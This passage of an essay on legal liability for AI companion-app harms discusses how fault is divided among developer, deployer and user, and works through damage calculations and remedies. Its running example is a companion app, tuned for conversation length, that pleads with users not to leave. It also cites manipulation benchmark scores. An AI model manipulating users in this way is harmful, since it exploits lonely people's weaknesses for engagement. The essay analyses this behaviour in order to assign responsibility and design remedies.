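They also say that a person's assigned tasks should not conflict with their other duties. If a manager tells an engineer both to lengthen conversations and to protect users from manipulation, those tasks conflict, and the manager is responsible for the conflict. This approach is better than Hilbert's for deciding what each party must now do, because a party can have a duty to put something right without deserving blame. However, it does not determine each party's share of responsibility, which a court needs to know when it divides a loss.

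### What companies chose, knew and could change

Each party's fair share of responsibility depends on what it chose, what it knew or should have known, and what it could have changed. The developer's choices in training can matter a good deal. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. He concludes that the differences reflect commercial choices. They may also reflect what developers had learned by the time they built each model. Either way, a deployer can compare such scores before choosing a model.

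The AI firm can also see patterns that no single deployer can, for example if twenty licensees tune its model for conversation length and fifteen report that it pleads with users to stay. Custers and colleagues distinguish a duty to report a problem from a duty to solve it. The firm may be unable to retrain its licensees' apps, but it can warn them. The firm's share of responsibility should be small if it sold a sound model with an honest warning. It should be larger if the firm withheld test results, and larger still if its engineers helped with the tuning, as Megan Garcia alleged of Google.

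The app company will usually deserve the largest share, because it chose the metric and can change it without asking anyone's permission.

### The user's share

If an app's manipulation helped cause a user to be careless with her own health, the company cannot fairly hold her wholly responsible for that carelessness, though it may argue that she could have closed the app.

In the American case *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a young man crushed his hand in a factory press with no safety guard. New Jersey's highest court held that the manufacturer could not use his carelessness as a defense, because guards are meant to protect workers from their own carelessness. Similarly, one reason to test how an AI companion responds when users say goodbye is that lonely people find it hard to resist a plea to stay.

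People also tend to blame whoever is closest to an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have helped cool the reactor because misleading readings suggested that there was too much water. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks. Early news reports nevertheless concentrated on human error.

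Criminal law can also punish only the person supervising an automated system. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its software misidentified her. The car's original safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were switched off. Porter and colleagues note that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone was convicted and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

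Elish wrote about operators and public perceptions, so applying her idea to manipulated users extends it. One of her cases suggests a limit to the idea. Technicians who gave patients massive overdoses with the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame, partly because the danger emerged slowly and investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Harm from a companion app also emerges slowly, so its user might escape blame too. But Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. This worry applies strongly to the companion's user, who may blame her own weak will for staying.

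Users share responsibility in some cases. An adult who defeats a safeguard to get harmful advice is partly responsible for what follows, and one who uses a chatbot to write manipulative messages to a former partner may be mainly responsible. A user's responsibility also depends on when she makes a choice. If she turns off an AI companion's bedtime limit in her first week, after a clear warning, she does so before becoming attached to the companion. Ignoring the same warning after six months of pleas from the companion should count much less against her.

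Users also help train these systems. Custers and colleagues argue that this gives them some responsibility, at least for providing correct data, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users turned racist within 16 hours. People who deliberately corrupt a system deserve blame. But Cooper and colleagues warn that companies can use participation in training to shift blame onto the people harmed. The companion's user supplied a few messages among millions, probably without knowing that they would become training data, and she sent some of them only because its plea had kept her in the conversation.

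### Dividing a loss of $1,000,000

Suppose a user of the companion app becomes severely depressed and loses her job after a year of pleas from the app and poor sleep. A court finds that the app caused this and values the loss at $1,000,000. It assigns 25% of the fault to the developer, which discovered the pleading in its tests and told no one; 65% to the deployer, which chose the metric and ignored its logs; and 10% to the user, who switched off the bedtime limit in her first week. These figures are invented, and another court might choose different ones.

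Under comparative fault, the user's 10% share of responsibility reduces her award to $900,000. If both companies can pay, the developer owes $250,000 and the deployer $650,000. In a few American states that still follow an older rule, any fault on her part could defeat a negligence claim.

Now suppose that the deployer is insolvent and has no insurance. What the user receives depends on the legal rule for unpaid shares.

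| Rule | Developer pays | User is left to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| California's mixed rule for negligence | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| The unpaid share is divided by remaining fault | $714,286 | $285,714 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 |

Joint and several liability lets the user collect the whole award from either company. If the developer pays the award, it can demand $650,000 from the deployer, but that claim is worthless if the deployer has no money. California applies this rule to financial losses but not to harms such as pain and distress. If $400,000 of the loss is financial, the developer owes 90% of that, or $360,000, plus 25% of the remaining $600,000, or $150,000, for a total of $510,000. The third rule, from a 1977 model law, splits the deployer's unpaid $650,000 between the developer and the user in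 the ratio 25 to 10.

If each party pays only its share, a woman with 10% of the fault bears three quarters of the loss. Making the developer pay $900,000 for 25% of the fault looks harsh, but it avoids that result. The developer is better able than she is to deal with the risk of insolvency, since it chose to license its model to this company and could have insisted on insurance. However, developers might then refuse to license their models to small companies.

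The shares change depending on who chose the metric. If the developer sells a tuning service that rewards conversation length by default, and the deployer accepts that setting, a court might assign 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the user. If damages are $1 million and the deployer is insolvent, the developer pays $600,000 when it is liable only for its own share, or $900,000 under joint and several liability, because it must also cover the deployer's share.

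Suppose instead that the developer warned against rewarding length, banned it in the licence and had no sign that the deployer was breaking the ban. The developer's share might be zero and the deployer's 90%. If the deployer were insolvent, the user would recover nothing under any of the four rules, because joint liability applies only to parties that are themselves liable. But if the court found the warning slightly inadequate and put the developer even 1% at fault, full joint and several liability would make the developer owe $900,000.

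The user might also have chosen the metric herself, by downloading a free model and tuning it for long conversations. She would then be both deployer and user, and a court might assign her 90% of the fault. At best she would recover $100,000 from the developer. In many states she would recover nothing, because they bar claims by people who bear more than half the fault.

### Remedies and their costs

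Hilbert identifies four problems that his framework leaves open: dividing responsibility among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harm that emerges after release, and the slowness of courts.

For harm with many contributors, he suggests borrowing from American toxic waste cleanup law, which makes each company involved liable for the whole cost unless it proves that it should pay less. This helps victims, but the heaviest burden falls on whichever company is still solvent. He also suggests pooled funds. For example, a tax on each vaccine dose pays compensation for vaccine injuries in the United States, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance fund. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

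A fund would compensate victims when the deployer is insolvent. A levy of ten cents a month on ten million companion users would raise $12 million a year, enough for thirteen awards of $900,000. But careful companies would pay as much per user as careless ones, and would probably pass the cost on to their customers. A flat levy would also give no company a reason to stop rewarding length. Regulators could vary the levy with the rate of manipulative replies in independent tests, but companies might then tune their apps to pass the tests.

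For opaque models, Hilbert would presume a defect when the system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU's new product rules contain similar presumptions. The presumption burdens small deployers most, because they must defend a product built on a model they cannot inspect. The user must still show that the system caused her depression before the presumption applies, and that is her hardest task.

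Custers and colleagues would go further and presume that each party involved is liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care. They concede that this could discourage innovation. Read literally, their rule would also make a company liable when it owed a duty and fulfilled it. A better version would let companies avoid liability by proving that they had met their duty.

For harm that emerges after release, Hilbert mostly proposes clarifying who must monitor a system and respond. If a deployer removes safeguards, responsibility should move from the developer to the deployer. Contracts can settle much of this in advance. The AI firm could forbid tuning for length, require tests, and make the deployer agree to reimburse any damages the firm has to pay. But small deployers have little power to refuse such terms, and an insolvent deployer can't reimburse anyone. Companies can also use contracts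 against users. Cooper and colleagues describe terms of service that let software firms keep ownership of a product while denying liability for it.

Compulsory insurance would do more for the user. If the deployer had to carry a $1 million policy, the insurer would cover the deployer's $650,000 share, and she would receive her full $900,000 even if each company paid only its own share. Deployers would pay the premiums, and insurers would have little past data for setting them. Insurance would also tend to fail in the worst cases, because policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. A company that had read the pleas and kept them for the revenue might have no cover.

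Because courts are slow, Hilbert proposes an agency that combines the mission of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, with the administrative design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He points out that existing AI institutes can test systems but cannot order a recall. An agency with that power could make the companion company change its reward within weeks, whereas the Raines were still waiting for a trial more than a year after they sued OpenAI. Taxpayers and companies would pay for this, and small companies would find approval hardest to afford.

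Hilbert would require approval only for some systems with serious consequences and leave most others, including entertainment recommenders, to the courts. Leaving recommenders to the courts is odd, since the verdict against Instagram and YouTube is one of his main examples. Approval before release would also miss pleas that a companion app learned in a later round of tuning, unless the agency reviewed the reward used in tuning as well as the finished app. The power to order a recall would not provide compensation to people who had been harmed.

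Courts, insurers and agencies all need records. If companies had to log each objective, round of tuning, test result and release decision, a court could see who chose the metric and when anyone noticed the pleas. Keeping these logs would cost companies relatively little, but storing conversations as well would put users' privacy at risk. Logs can show that a plea kept a user online without showing that it made her ill. The company that holds the logs also has a motive to record less.

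Incident reporting would spread such knowledge between companies. A deployer that found its app pleading with users would have to tell the developer and a regulator, and the developer would have to warn its other licensees. A duty to report works badly without a duty to test, because the burden falls on companies that look for problems, and a company may have the fewest reports only because it never read its logs.
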